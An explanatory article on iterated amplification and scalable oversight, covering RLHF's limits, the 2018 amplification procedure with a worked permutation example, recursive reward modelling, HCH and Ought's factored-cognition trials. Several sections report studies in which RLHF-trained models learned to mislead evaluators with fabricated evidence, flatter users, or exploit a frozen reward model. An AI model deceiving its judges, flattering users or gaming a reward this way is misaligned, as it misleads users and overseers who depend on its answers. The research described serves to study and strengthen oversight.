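# Iterated amplification: getting accurate human feedback on tasks people cannot judge unaided

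## Why direct human labels stop working, and what amplification changes

Iterated amplification is a method for training an AI system on tasks that are too large or too difficult for a person to demonstrate or grade. A person still decides what counts as a good answer, but gets help, usually from copies of the model being trained, which each answer an easier question. The model then learns from the judgement the person reaches with this help. The researcher Paul Christiano proposed the method in the mid-2010s. It is part of scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise models on tasks that people cannot easily evaluate.

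### Where a training signal comes from

A machine-learning system improves only if it gets a training signal, which is feedback during training on which of its outputs are better. In the easiest cases, a computer can produce this signal. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives the examples of scoring a game of Go and checking whether a set of numbers is in the right order.

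Most useful work has no such score, so people supply the signal. In direct human labelling, a person without help from a model either demonstrates the task (labelling an image, steering a robot, writing a model reply) or grades attempts at it. For chatbots, the grading is usually done through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare or rate the model's outputs. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements, and then adjust the first model to produce outputs the reward model scores highly. They use a reward model because this last step needs far more judgements than people could give. Developers still use this arrangement. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation (2026)* notes that the training of language models often relies on human labels and feedback, and that the feedback may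 become less reliable as the domains become more complex.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), which introduced iterated amplification to machine-learning researchers, sorts tasks by the training signal available for them. Its examples cover supervised learning, where a model copies correct answers, and reinforcement learning, where it maximises a score.

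| | Algorithmic signal | Human signal | Beyond human scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | Learning data structures | Image classification | Long-term prediction |
| Reinforcement learning | Playing games | Driving "well" | Designing a transit system |

A task is beyond human scale when one person can neither perform it nor take in enough of the material to judge how well an AI system performs it. The paper's examples include economic policy and the security of a large computer network.

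The transit system shows why the tasks in the right-hand column are hard. Suppose a city wants to train a model to judge which of two public transit designs is better. It could train the model to imitate people's choices, but those may be far from the best ones. It could wait to see how real networks turn out, but each result would take ten years to arrive. In practice, developers often pick a short-term measure that tends to correlate with what they want, such as users' reported satisfaction. Christiano and colleagues warn that a system which maximises such a measure aggressively may keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

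### What a model learns from people who are out of their depth

The simplest harm is that the labels are wrong and the model does no better than the labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a task where language models do much better than people. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, the task is to pick the man's. Guessing would get 50% right, and five annotators got 60% of the test pairs right but only 53.8% of the training pairs. A pretrained model reached 80% when it learned from correct labels, and fell well short of that when it learned from the annotators' labels. The test was small, with 48 training pairs placed in the model's prompt, and guessing an author's gender is not an important task. But it isolates the problem, because the model already had the ability and the human labels failed to draw it out.

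A worse harm follows when people grade outputs and the model is trained to win their approval, because any feature that makes a wrong answer look right then earns reward. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tests for this in an ordinary training pipeline that never instructs the model to deceive. The paper distinguishes three rewards. The oracle reward is what the developer wants, here a correct answer. The human reward is the verdict of a person with limited time. The proxy reward is the automatic substitute that training maximises, and it shares the weaknesses of the human verdicts it is based on.

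The experiment used two tasks with known correct answers. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a short program. The researchers trained models of about seven billion parameters with RLHF, then asked people to judge 250 outputs from before training and 250 from after. For the reading task they hired 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, who had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run the code. The judges earned more for correct verdicts.

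| Task, and source of the reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading; human verdicts on the same task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading; general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming; two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

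Correctness barely rose in any of the three set-ups, and in the first row the evaluators did worse than chance. On the programs, they spent slightly longer after the models were trained than before (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But the trained models invented more plausible evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their programs were also harder to read, and faulty ones could still pass every test the evaluator thought to write.

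Wen and colleagues also trained models on the oracle reward. Those models did become more correct, and they misled people far less often when they were wrong, which suggests that the flawed signal was the cause. The evidence is limited because the models were small even for 2024 and the people judging them were in a hurry. For the programs, the researchers also used passing the two simplest tests in place of a human verdict, although this agreed with real verdicts about as well as the evaluators agreed with one another. But haste cannot be the whole explanation, because the human verdicts behind the first row's reward model came from people with no time limit, and training on them still produced a model that misled its judges.

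A later experiment found the same pattern in shopping advice, where customers don't yet know how a purchase will turn out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots that could see the features of several products, while the customer could not. One chatbot learned from ratings given at the end of the conversation, and another from ratings given after the customer had found out whether the purchase met their stated need. A language model played the customer during training, so that stage did not directly test human feedback, but 200 people then tried the trained chatbots.

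| Chatbot learned from | Rating at once (of 5) | Rating once the outcome was known | Benefit to the buyer (−1 to 1) | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| Ratings after the simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

Customers of the first chatbot were on average worse off than if they had bought nothing, which would score zero on the benefit scale. A developer who looked only at the immediate ratings would have judged the two chatbots equal. *Machine Bullshit (2025)* similarly reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of responses earned the top satisfaction rating, while empty rhetoric, unverified claims and two other kinds of misleading language became more frequent on a marketplace benchmark.

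A similar problem appeared in a product in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which, combined with other changes, probably weakened the main signal that had held flattery in check. Trials with a small number of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, since several things changed at once and the diagnosis was an early one, but it shows that users' approval and experienced testers' judgement differed before the launch.

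### The proposal: the same human goal, with more help

Iterated amplification keeps the human as the source of the goal and helps the human judge harder tasks. Christiano and colleagues write Amplify^H(X) for the combined system of a human H and several copies of the model X, which answer subquestions from H. For the transit designs, one copy might estimate construction costs and another might work out which groups of residents each design serves badly. H would then weigh up the answers. This step is called amplification. In the next step, distillation, X learns from the combined system as it would ordinarily learn from H alone. The improved X then gives H better help in the next round. Even if ten copies working together do only 10% better than one, the single copy can still learn from them.

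The method keeps a human involved, even though the model does most of the work, because nothing else defines success on these tasks. Christiano and colleagues point out that with an external measure of a good transit system, nobody would need to propose subquestions, and an AI system could simply search for whatever predictor worked best. Without one, the way the human combines the answers defines success. Someone has to decide how much disruption during construction is acceptable, or how to weigh a faster journey for one district against a cheaper fare for another, and these are partly questions of value. The hope is that X learns those values along with the skill. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that improved by learning from its own searches, differs in this respect because the rules of Go determined who had won.

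Without human labels, a model can fail to learn what a particular person prefers. Wen and colleagues' 2025 method trains a model on labels that the model itself finds mutually consistent, with no human labels, and it does very well on several standard tasks. But when they tested it on the preferences of an invented user who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, it did no better than guessing. However capable the model was, it could not have inferred this user's taste from its general idea of a good poem.

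The proposal assumes that people can break a large task into clearer, smaller parts and can do the smallest parts themselves. OpenAI used network security as an example. A person can divide "defend a collection of servers and routers" into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and the interaction between them, and can also judge whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. In 2018, it was an open question whether people could do this for interesting real work. That year's experiments used five algorithmic puzzles and replaced the human with a hand-written program, so according to the paper they provide no evidence on this question.

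The idea was by then a few years old. Christiano had worked it out in a series of online posts. A critic's summary of his approach, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2018), cites two of them, "ALBA" and "Iterated Distillation and Amplification". The second title, often shortened to IDA, became a common name for the whole scheme. Christiano wanted a way to build AI systems that try to do what their users want and are as capable as any system built without that care, which is a broader goal than better labels. The OpenAI paper, published in October 2018, turned the scheme into a training procedure that others could run.

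### Deciding whether a task is past unaided judgement

Amplification takes more resources than asking people directly, so the first step is to decide whether a task needs it. The most direct check is to give ordinary evaluators and experts the same sample of outputs and count how often they disagree. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduces a set of reward models, describes comparisons that people without the relevant expertise could not easily decide, and reports that language models were more reliable than its human annotators on mathematics and coding. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) states that existing reward models already outperform non-expert raters in many cases. Collecting more labels from the same people will not help on such tasks.

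The check assumes that the experts agree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), mental-health experts rated chatbot responses, and on one factor, boundaries, their agreement was 0.087 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. The paper attributes this largely to the experts' different frameworks. An assistant that finds more facts would not settle such a dispute, and a developer who read the disagreement as a lack of ability would be solving the wrong problem.

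When outcomes arrive soon enough, they are a better standard than expert judgment. In the shopping study, asking each participant one further question revealed the kind of gap to look for, a fall from 3.74 to 2.65. For a transit system, the same check takes a decade, although old projects with known results could be used in place of new ones.

Asking the same evaluators again, with more time, is also worthwhile. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that annotators' inconsistency in two RLHF datasets was systematic, leaning in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. An evaluator this inconsistent may have no settled view to amplify. But consistency is weak evidence of accuracy, since the five annotators who guessed who wrote blog posts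 were perfectly consistent and wrong 40% of the time.

Giving evaluators more time can also show that they don't need an assistant. In the 2024 reading experiment by Wen and colleagues, evaluators with three minutes misjudged more than 40% of answers even before RLHF, yet the correct answers came from small groups of people who read the same passages without a time limit. People could do this task unaided, so a longer deadline might have been a simpler remedy than an assistant. The case for amplification rests on the items that evaluators still misjudge when they have all the time they can use.

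## The training loop, step by step

In their 2018 paper, Christiano and colleagues built Amplify^H(X), the combined system of a person H and copies of the model X, by delegation. H receives a question Q and asks a first subquestion, Q₁. A copy of X answers it with A₁. H reads that answer, asks Q₂, and carries on for a fixed number k of subquestions before giving a final answer, A. Because H sees each answer before choosing the next subquestion, a later one can build on an earlier one. The full exchange forms a transcript:

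τ = (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A)

The subquestions and the final answer are H's decisions, and the answers in between come from X.

### Four processes at once

Training takes far more answers than a person could give, so the 2018 procedure adds a second model, H', which learns to predict what H would do. Four processes run in parallel:

1. The system draws a question from the training questions, H answers it with X's help, and the system saves the transcript.
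2. H' trains on these transcripts to predict each subquestion and each final answer.
3. The system draws more questions, H' and X answer them together without H, and the system saves each question with its final answer.
4. X trains on these pairs to give the final answer directly, without any subquestions.

The fourth process is the distillation step. It replaces a slow exchange of many calls with a single answer from X.

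H' only has to learn which subquestion comes next and how to combine the answers, so it should need far fewer examples from H than X would need to learn the whole task. Many questions come with a long context, such as a hundred-page design document. X receives all of it, while H and H' work from the questions and answers alone, and H can look up small parts of the context when needed. In principle, this lets a person supervise answers about material too long to read.

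The developers cannot train H' once and then dismiss H, because how H combines X's answers depends on what those answers are, and they change as X is trained. If H has only received nonsense from X, H has not yet shown what they would do with good answers. The first process therefore has to continue throughout training.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) describes the same loop as separate rounds. In each round, a system X_k answers the simpler questions, the user combines its answers into a best guess, and a stronger system X_{k+1} trains on that guess as if it were the correct answer. This version is easier to follow, but in the 2018 procedure all of these steps run at the same time.

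### From random answers to a moving target

X begins by answering at random. Its answers to H's subquestions are useless, so the training targets for hard questions are useless too. But H can answer some questions without help, so the targets for those are correct from the start, and X learns to copy them. H can then use X's correct answers to simple subquestions to answer slightly harder questions, which X learns next.

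Each improvement in X also improves Amplify^H(X), the system X is learning to imitate. Answers produced with an earlier, weaker X therefore go out of date, so the training procedure discards each question-and-answer pair after using it about ten times. The researchers also used an average of X's recent versions, rather than the latest one, to help answer questions. Early experiments suggested that this made training more stable.

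In the experiments, X never quite matched the accuracy of the combined system it was imitating. The combined system was slightly less accurate on each new level of difficulty than X was on the level below, because it needed several of X's answers to be right at once. A later section discusses whether these losses build up over many levels.

### A worked example

One of the 2018 tasks is simple enough to do by hand. A permutation σ is a rule that sends each item in a set to an item in the same set, with no two going to the same place. Take this one, on the numbers 1 to 8:

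| x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ(x) | 4 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The question is where 1 ends up after thirteen applications of σ, written σ¹³(1). H can look up a single application in the table. Christiano and colleagues call this a primitive question, and the correct answer comes straight from the context instead of from X. For anything longer, H follows one of two rules, depending on whether the number of applications is even or odd:

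σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x)))

Since 13 is 2 × 6 + 1, the second rule gives σ¹³(1) = σ(σ⁶(σ⁶(1))). H first asks X for σ⁶(1), and X answers 8. H then asks X for σ⁶(8), and X answers 6. H then looks up σ(6) in the table and finds 3, which is the answer. Following the table for thirteen steps from 1 also gives 3.

X could answer the two questions about σ⁶ because it had already trained on such questions. When H answered those, H asked X for σ³ twice: σ³(1) is 2, and σ³(2) is 8. X had learned σ³ earlier still, from answers that H found with three lookups (1 to 4, 4 to 7, 7 to 2). The levels build up like this:

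| Round | Number of applications | H looks up | H asks X for | X learns to answer directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2–3 | Every step | Nothing | 2–3 applications |
| 2 | 4–7 | The last step, if the number is odd | Two answers about 2 or 3 applications | 4–7 applications |
| 3 | 8–15, including 13 | The last step, if odd | Two answers about 4–7 applications | 8–15 applications |
| 4 | 16–31 | The last step, if odd | Two answers about 8–15 applications | 16–31 applications |
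| 5 | 32–63 | The last step, if odd | Two answers about 16–31 applications | 32–63 applications |

In real training the rounds overlap, because questions of every length appear from the beginning. A question about thirteen applications of σ that comes up too early gets a bad target. If X wrongly says that σ⁶(1) is 2, H then asks for σ⁶(2) and reaches a wrong final answer, with no way of noticing the mistake. That target harms X's training until the system discards it and a better X helps to make a new one.

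The system generates a new random permutation for each context, so X has to learn a procedure that works on any of them rather than memorise one table. The loop uses H's method of halving the problem only to produce training answers, one level at a time, and X is free to find a quicker way to answer the question. Christiano and colleagues consider this freedom important, because solving the parts of an interesting problem separately can be much less efficient than solving it as a whole.

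### The 2018 experiments

The researchers tried the loop on five puzzles of this kind. The last column of the table shows how many times the system consulted H during training.

| Task | Question | How H divides it | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does x go after k applications? | Halve the number of applications | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined in terms of others? | Find the values of the variables in its definition | 6,000 |
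| Wildcard search | What is the sum of a function over all inputs that match a pattern with gaps? | Fill the first gap with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group of linked points that contains x? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask for that point's label | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y in a network? | Find the first step, then ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |

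Training began with problems of size 8 and worked up to size 64. The system raised the difficulty whenever X matched at least 85% of the answers in its training data. Those answers came from H' and X, so raising the difficulty didn't require the correct solutions.

The researchers did know the solutions, and used them to train a second model by ordinary supervised learning. X learned all five tasks about as well as this second model, with at worst a modest slowdown. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of correctly labelled examples, compared with the 6,000 to 24,000 calls to H. The method therefore greatly reduced the expert's work, but X still trained on a vast number of examples, which H' and X had produced together. Each new answer took between three and ten calls to both H' and X, so the method used about twice as much computation per question as supervised learning. The researchers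 produced the answers on a separate machine while X was training, so the extra computation did not lengthen the training time.

The experiments used a hand-coded algorithm in place of H, so they can't show whether people can divide real questions, which the next section covers. They also can't show how well the loop works when the human makes mistakes, because the algorithm's rules were exactly right and the lookups never returned an error. OpenAI said in its announcement that using a real human would introduce complications, and left that for later. The first large trial with human labellers came afterwards, on book summaries.

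The five puzzles show that the loop can work. This was not obvious, because X was learning from answers made with its own help, and at the start those answers were mostly wrong. Training could have settled on nonsense that H' and X agreed on.

Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need many more examples from H, since predicting a person's decisions might take a high-quality language model. They still expected a saving, because they considered dividing a task and combining the parts strictly easier than solving it without X. The five puzzles were designed to make this true, but for a task such as comparing transit systems it is a prediction about people that the puzzles could not test.

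### Choices the designer has to make

The loop leaves several things unspecified, including which questions X trains on. X has to train on every kind of subquestion that H will ask, as well as on the questions the developer cares about. If X had trained only on questions about applying the permutation thirteen times, it would never have learned to answer questions about applying it six times, and H would have kept getting useless answers to those subquestions.

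The frequency of each kind of question also matters, partly because it determines how X divides its limited capacity among them. About half the numbers from 2 to 63 are 32 or higher, so picking numbers evenly would have given X a lot of practice on the hardest questions and little on the easy ones that the rest depend on. The researchers instead gave each of the five bands in the table above the same chance of being picked. They could do this because they knew in advance which subquestions would come up. A developer with a real task starts from a list of interesting questions and has to work out what H will need to ask. For the transit designs, that might include thousands of small questions about the cost of comparable tunnels, even though nobody wants a model just for those.

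Another choice is how X helps. The human can delegate subquestions to it, but *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines amplification more loosely, as a human answering a question with access to a model. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, an October 2017 post, Christiano also suggested a model that repeatedly updates a set of working notes, so that calling it many times amounts to thinking about one issue for longer.

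The designer also has to decide what X learns from the combined system. In the 2018 experiments, X learned to reproduce the combined system's answers, an approach that *An overview of 11 proposals* calls imitative amplification. Alternatively, the combined system can score X's attempts, and X can train to get high scores. Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important applications would use this approach.

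Training X by imitation requires H and the copies of X to produce a good answer themselves. With a reward, they only have to recognise one, so X might find answers they would never have thought of. But a reward also brings back the risk that X learns to mislead its judges, even when they have help. Imitation gives X no incentive to mislead them, because it trains X towards the answer the combined system would have given.

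### The reward version

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) worked out the reward version in detail in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* and named it recursive reward modelling. Most of them worked at DeepMind, and their paper appeared a month after OpenAI's. The method starts from ordinary reward modelling, as in RLHF, and applies it to agents (models that take actions).

The user first trains an agent, A₁, in this way on a task they can judge alone. A₁ then helps the user judge the next agent, A₂, which helps the user judge A₃, and so on. Each agent might help by summarising a large amount of material, supplying background information or solving a smaller problem the user gives it.

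One of the paper's examples is an agent that writes fantasy novels. To reward it properly, the user would have to read every draft in full. Assistants could instead summarise the plot, check the spelling and grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess how well the prose flows. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, and most educated people could do them, so the user can train the assistants first. In the 2018 experiments, X answered the same types of question at every level, whereas here the assistants help evaluate novels and the agent they help train writes them. Leike and colleagues nevertheless describe their method as an instance of iterated amplification, with reward modelling in place of imitation.

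The method assumes that judging a result is usually easier than producing it. The paper supports this with an analogy from the theory of computation. Finding a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once can take exponential time with known methods, but checking a proposed trip is quick. If an agent proposes x and a user checks it, together they can handle problems of the form "there is an x such that φ(x)", where φ is the check. An assistant adds a layer by responding to x with y, and the user then judges x given y. This corresponds to "there is an x such that, for every y, φ(x, y)". Further assistants allow more layers, and almost any formal statement that mathematicians care about can be written with a finite number of them.

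The analogy shows how far the method could reach if every agent did its job perfectly, but not that trained agents will do so. It also fits some tasks badly. Leike and colleagues concede that a yes-or-no answer may be no easier to check than to produce, although they argue that asking for an explanation makes checking easier than producing again.

Training with a reward also makes gaps in the evaluation more dangerous. If the user and the assistants overlook some aspect of the novel, the agent may change that aspect in any way that earns a higher reward for other aspects. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose a way to divide the evaluation and another look for what the division leaves out.

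An agent can exploit a reward model that has stopped learning, even if the list of criteria is complete. The paper reproduces an experiment on Atari video games in which researchers froze a trained reward model and trained a new agent against it. The predicted reward kept rising while the real game score collapsed. If people keep giving feedback as the agent changes, they have a chance to notice such tricks and correct them. H has to stay involved while X improves for the same reason. Leike and colleagues had not tested the recursive procedure itself, and they presented it as a research direction that might not succeed.

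### What AlphaZero had that amplification lacks

A loop with the same structure had already worked well in board games, where it is called expert iteration. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) applied it to Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. The expert was a search program that ran 10,000 simulated games before each move. The apprentice was a neural network that learned to predict the expert's choice immediately. The apprentice then steered the next search towards promising moves, which made the expert stronger and gave the apprentice better moves to copy.

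Both halves of the loop worked. The trained network, playing without any search, won 87 of 162 games against the search program it had learned from, so distillation had lost very little. When the network guided the search, it won 97% of games against the search alone. The guided search took about twice as long, but the extra time could not explain the gain, since doubling the number of simulations in the ordinary search raised its win rate only to 56%.

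AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go, used the same idea. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, started it from random play with no knowledge beyond the rules. Within four hours it was outperforming Stockfish, a leading chess program. For each position, its network produced a set of move probabilities p and a prediction v of the result. Training minimised this quantity:

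l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term compares the predicted result v with z, the actual result of the finished game, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The rules of chess determine z, whatever the network predicted. The middle term is the distillation step, which pushes the network's move probabilities p towards π, the probabilities produced by the slower search. The last term keeps the network's weights θ small.

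Iterated amplification has an equivalent of the middle term but nothing like the first. In the comments on Christiano's 2017 post, one reader pointed out that somebody eventually wins a game of Go, even when both players choose bad moves, and that this keeps the network's predictions at least partly tied to reality. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero, the earlier program that AlphaZero generalised, was "better-grounded" than iterated amplification and more likely to be stable. He added that this was part of the reason for the experiments on the five puzzles.

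Without a final score, the loop depends on the questions that H can answer alone. In the permutation task, those questions are enough to ensure that X and Amplify^H(X) can agree on every question only if both are correct. Suppose training has settled and they do agree. For two or three applications, H uses only lookups, so those answers must be right. It follows that the answers for four to seven applications are right, then those for eight to fifteen, and so on up to 63.

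Other ways of dividing a question give no such guarantee. If H simply passed each question to X and repeated the reply, X's answers would always match the combined system's, however wrong they were, and training would correct nothing. The shortest-path task comes close to this, because H asks X for the first step from x to y, which is the question H is trying to answer. But H then compares X's suggestion with a second candidate, which half the time is a randomly chosen neighbour of x. H checks that both are one step from x and, if they are, keeps the one that is closer to y according to X. The random choices introduce routes that X had not suggested, and the checks reject impossible ones.

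The missing score also makes it harder to tell whether training has worked. Silver and colleagues could test AlphaZero by playing it against Stockfish, and it lost none of the 100 games. A developer using amplification on transit designs can measure how closely X agrees with the combined system, but this will not show whether both make the same mistake.

The same comparison applies to more recent proposals for language models. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) suggests starting with a pretrained model such as GPT-4o, letting it use much more computation on each answer, training it to produce those better answers without the extra computation, and repeating. This loop would skip the stage of random answers because a pretrained model already knows a great deal. But it replaces H with extra computation, which adds no new human judgement about what makes an answer good. On tasks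 without a reliable score, that judgement would have to come from somewhere else.

### HCH, the ideal behind the loop

If training went perfectly and continued for ever, X would answer each question exactly as H would after consulting X. Christiano had described this end point in 2016, in *Humans consulting HCH*. He imagined a person, Hugh, with a machine that perfectly imitates how Hugh would answer any question if Hugh had access to the same machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, without limit. He called this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH", an abbreviation that contains itself. In the notation used here:

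HCH = Amplify^H(HCH)

HCH is easiest to picture as a tree of people. For σ¹³(1), the copy of H at the top asks two others about six applications each. Each of those asks two more about three applications each, which they can answer from the table alone. That makes seven copies of H and thirteen lookups. The tree grows quickly on harder questions. If each person asked ten subquestions and the tree had ten levels below the first person, it would contain more than 11 billion copies of H. Nobody could run such a tree, so distillation is an attempt to train one model to give roughly the tree's answer.

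A real X can only approximate HCH. A reader's comment on the 2016 post describes HCH for a learning algorithm as the limit of a series of predictions. Level 0 is the algorithm's prediction of what the human would say, and each later level is a new prediction built on the one before. Reaching that limit would take infinitely many rounds of training. X also has limited capacity, and it learns mostly from H' instead of H.

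In the ideal reward version, the system produces whatever output would be rated highest by a human who has consulted the same system. Christiano guessed in 2016 that this version could probably become as capable as the learning algorithm behind it, and that the imitative version probably could not. He did not know whether either version would stay faithful to the human's judgement. A more cautious human might protect that judgement better, but would also get less out of the system.

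HCH helps to separate two ways the method can fail. X may fall short of HCH, in which case more training or a larger model could help. HCH may also give a bad answer itself, because the people in the tree divide the question badly or misunderstand it, and then even a perfect copy of HCH would be wrong. The 2018 experiments tested only the first kind of failure, because the rules for dividing the puzzles were correct from the start.

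## Dividing a question into parts a person can judge

The hand-written rules in the 2018 puzzles always divided a question correctly. Nobody has such rules for comparing transit systems, so amplification on real tasks depends on finding useful parts for each question and combining the answers. The assumption that this is possible is called factored cognition. The non-profit Ought spent several years testing it with human participants.

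Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. Suppose someone has 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question about a branch of physics they have never heard of. That is probably too little time to learn the basics. But they can give up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves, who also get 15 minutes each but work so fast that their answers arrive immediately. If each copy has 100 assistants too, that adds another 10,000 people. The question is which problems the group still couldn't solve, given that no one in it thinks for longer than 15 minutes.

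### Asking and combining

Dividing a question takes two operations, asking subquestions and combining their answers. One of Ought's examples asks how many cells there are in an adult frog of a particular species. H can ask for the volume of the frog and the volume of one cell, then divide the first by the second. H can make a mistake in either operation, for example by asking how long the frog lives, which is irrelevant, or by dividing the cell's volume by the frog's.

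Language models have had particular trouble combining answers to subquestions. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2022 finding by Press and colleagues that a model got the full question wrong about 40% of the time when it had answered every subquestion correctly.

The division can come from a fixed rule, from the human or from a model. With a fixed rule, a designer writes down the parts once and the system applies them to every question. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025), a survey, gives the example of software development, which is split into design, coding, review and testing. A fixed rule suits work whose steps people already know. The model doesn't have to plan, so results vary less, and the designer can study the rule before training starts. But the rule divides an unusual question the same way as any other. OpenAI's trial on book summaries, the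 subject of the next section, used a fixed rule.

If H chooses the subquestions, H can adapt them to the case and to the answers so far. This takes human time and a skill that people don't reliably have. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) reports that the organisation first set up its experiments as a game, expecting participants to discover good strategies by trying to win, but many of their strategies suited only that game's rules. Ought's staff also found it hard to invent better strategies, and concluded that a few people needed to work on the problem full-time, preferably with a background in probability and logic.

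A model can propose a division with far less human effort, and Christiano and colleagues expected that H would eventually delegate even this step. In 2019, Ought trained GPT-2, an early language model, on human divisions of estimation questions like the one about the frog, but its steps matched the human ones only 15% of the time. Models now let designers fit the parts to each input, but *An Approach for Systematic Decomposition of Complex LLM Tasks* (2025) describes the existing methods as largely heuristic. It proposes rewriting a task as a set of formal constraints and using a measure of their complexity to decide where to divide it. That works for scheduling, where someone can write down the constraints, but it is hard to see how it would work for the social consequences of a railway. When a model proposes the parts, it also influences which questions the evaluator overlooks, so somebody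 has to check the list for omissions.

### The transit designs, part by part

An appendix to the 2018 paper by Christiano and colleagues shows how to divide a comparison of two transit designs into smaller questions. At the top level, H asks which design is more useful, which costs more in total, and what could go wrong with each. Most of the smaller questions under these are factual. H makes value judgements mainly when combining the answers.

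| Part | Facts that copies of X can find or estimate | Value judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Current ridership and its trend; capacity on key routes; delays, speeds and waiting times; the cost of the last mile | Whose needs count most, and how to weigh reliability against fares or coverage |
| Money | The cost of comparable projects, and how this one differs; each category of maintenance | How to trade costs now against costs later |
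| Other costs | Effects on the landscape; disruption during building; social consequences | How much disruption is acceptable, and for whom |
| Risks | Possible problems with each design | Which risks the city is willing to take |

Some questions mix facts and values. Forecasting how many people will use a line is a factual matter, but identifying "the most important considerations" for each group of passengers depends partly on what the passengers care about and partly on whose concerns H thinks the city should serve.

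The choice between two designs can depend on one value judgement, how to weigh present costs against future ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that design A costs 1,000 million to build and 20 million a year to maintain, while design B costs 700 million to build and 45 million a year to maintain. To compare them over 30 years, H needs a discount rate, the yearly percentage by which future money counts for less. At 3%, A is cheaper, at 1,392 million in today's money against 1,582 million for B. At 8%, B is cheaper, at 1,207 million against 1,225 million for A. Copies of X can look up interest rates and the returns on other uses of the money, but the appendix also lists "our intrinsic time preferences", which they cannot look up. Two people who differ in those preferences could accept every factual subanswer and still choose different designs.

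The published list stops three levels below the original question. Some entries, such as comparing average waiting times, are already close to leaf tasks, which are parts small enough for a person to do or judge without help. Others, such as identifying the social consequences of a transit system, are still about as open as the question they came from. The appendix shows how someone might begin to divide a real question, but nobody in the 2018 work finished dividing it into leaf tasks.

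### How much the parts have to help

Christiano and colleagues assume only that a human can coordinate several copies of the model X to do better than one copy alone. The division need not be efficient, as long as the subanswers help at all. Many tasks are hard to do in parallel, which is a problem for a team of people with a deadline, but in training the copies can work one after another.

However, the assumption must keep holding as X improves. A list of considerations that helps a weak model may add nothing for a stronger one that already takes them all into account. If that happens, the combined system is no better than X, and further training won't improve X. Modest help is enough to start the loop, but we can't infer from it how far the loop will go.

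Christiano and colleagues support the assumption by pointing to human organisations, which often do far better than any individual despite office politics and conflicting interests. Copies of X, by contrast, are trained only to solve the problem in front of them. The comparison has some merit, but people in organisations share a great deal of context. An engineer who designs brakes knows that the company is building a car, and can ask how heavy it will be. Goldhaber and Evans, in *Solving math problems by relay*, point out that in most real collaborations everyone knows the overall task. Their stricter version of factored cognition calls for self-contained subtasks, which somebody could solve without having seen the original problem. The success of companies is weak evidence that this version would work.

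### People who see only a fragment

Goldhaber, Evans and the Ought team tested a version of this in late 2018. They gave 103 programmers puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people solve by writing code. Each programmer worked for ten minutes, then passed a shared document and the code to another who had never seen the problem. The programmers started 40 problems and solved four.

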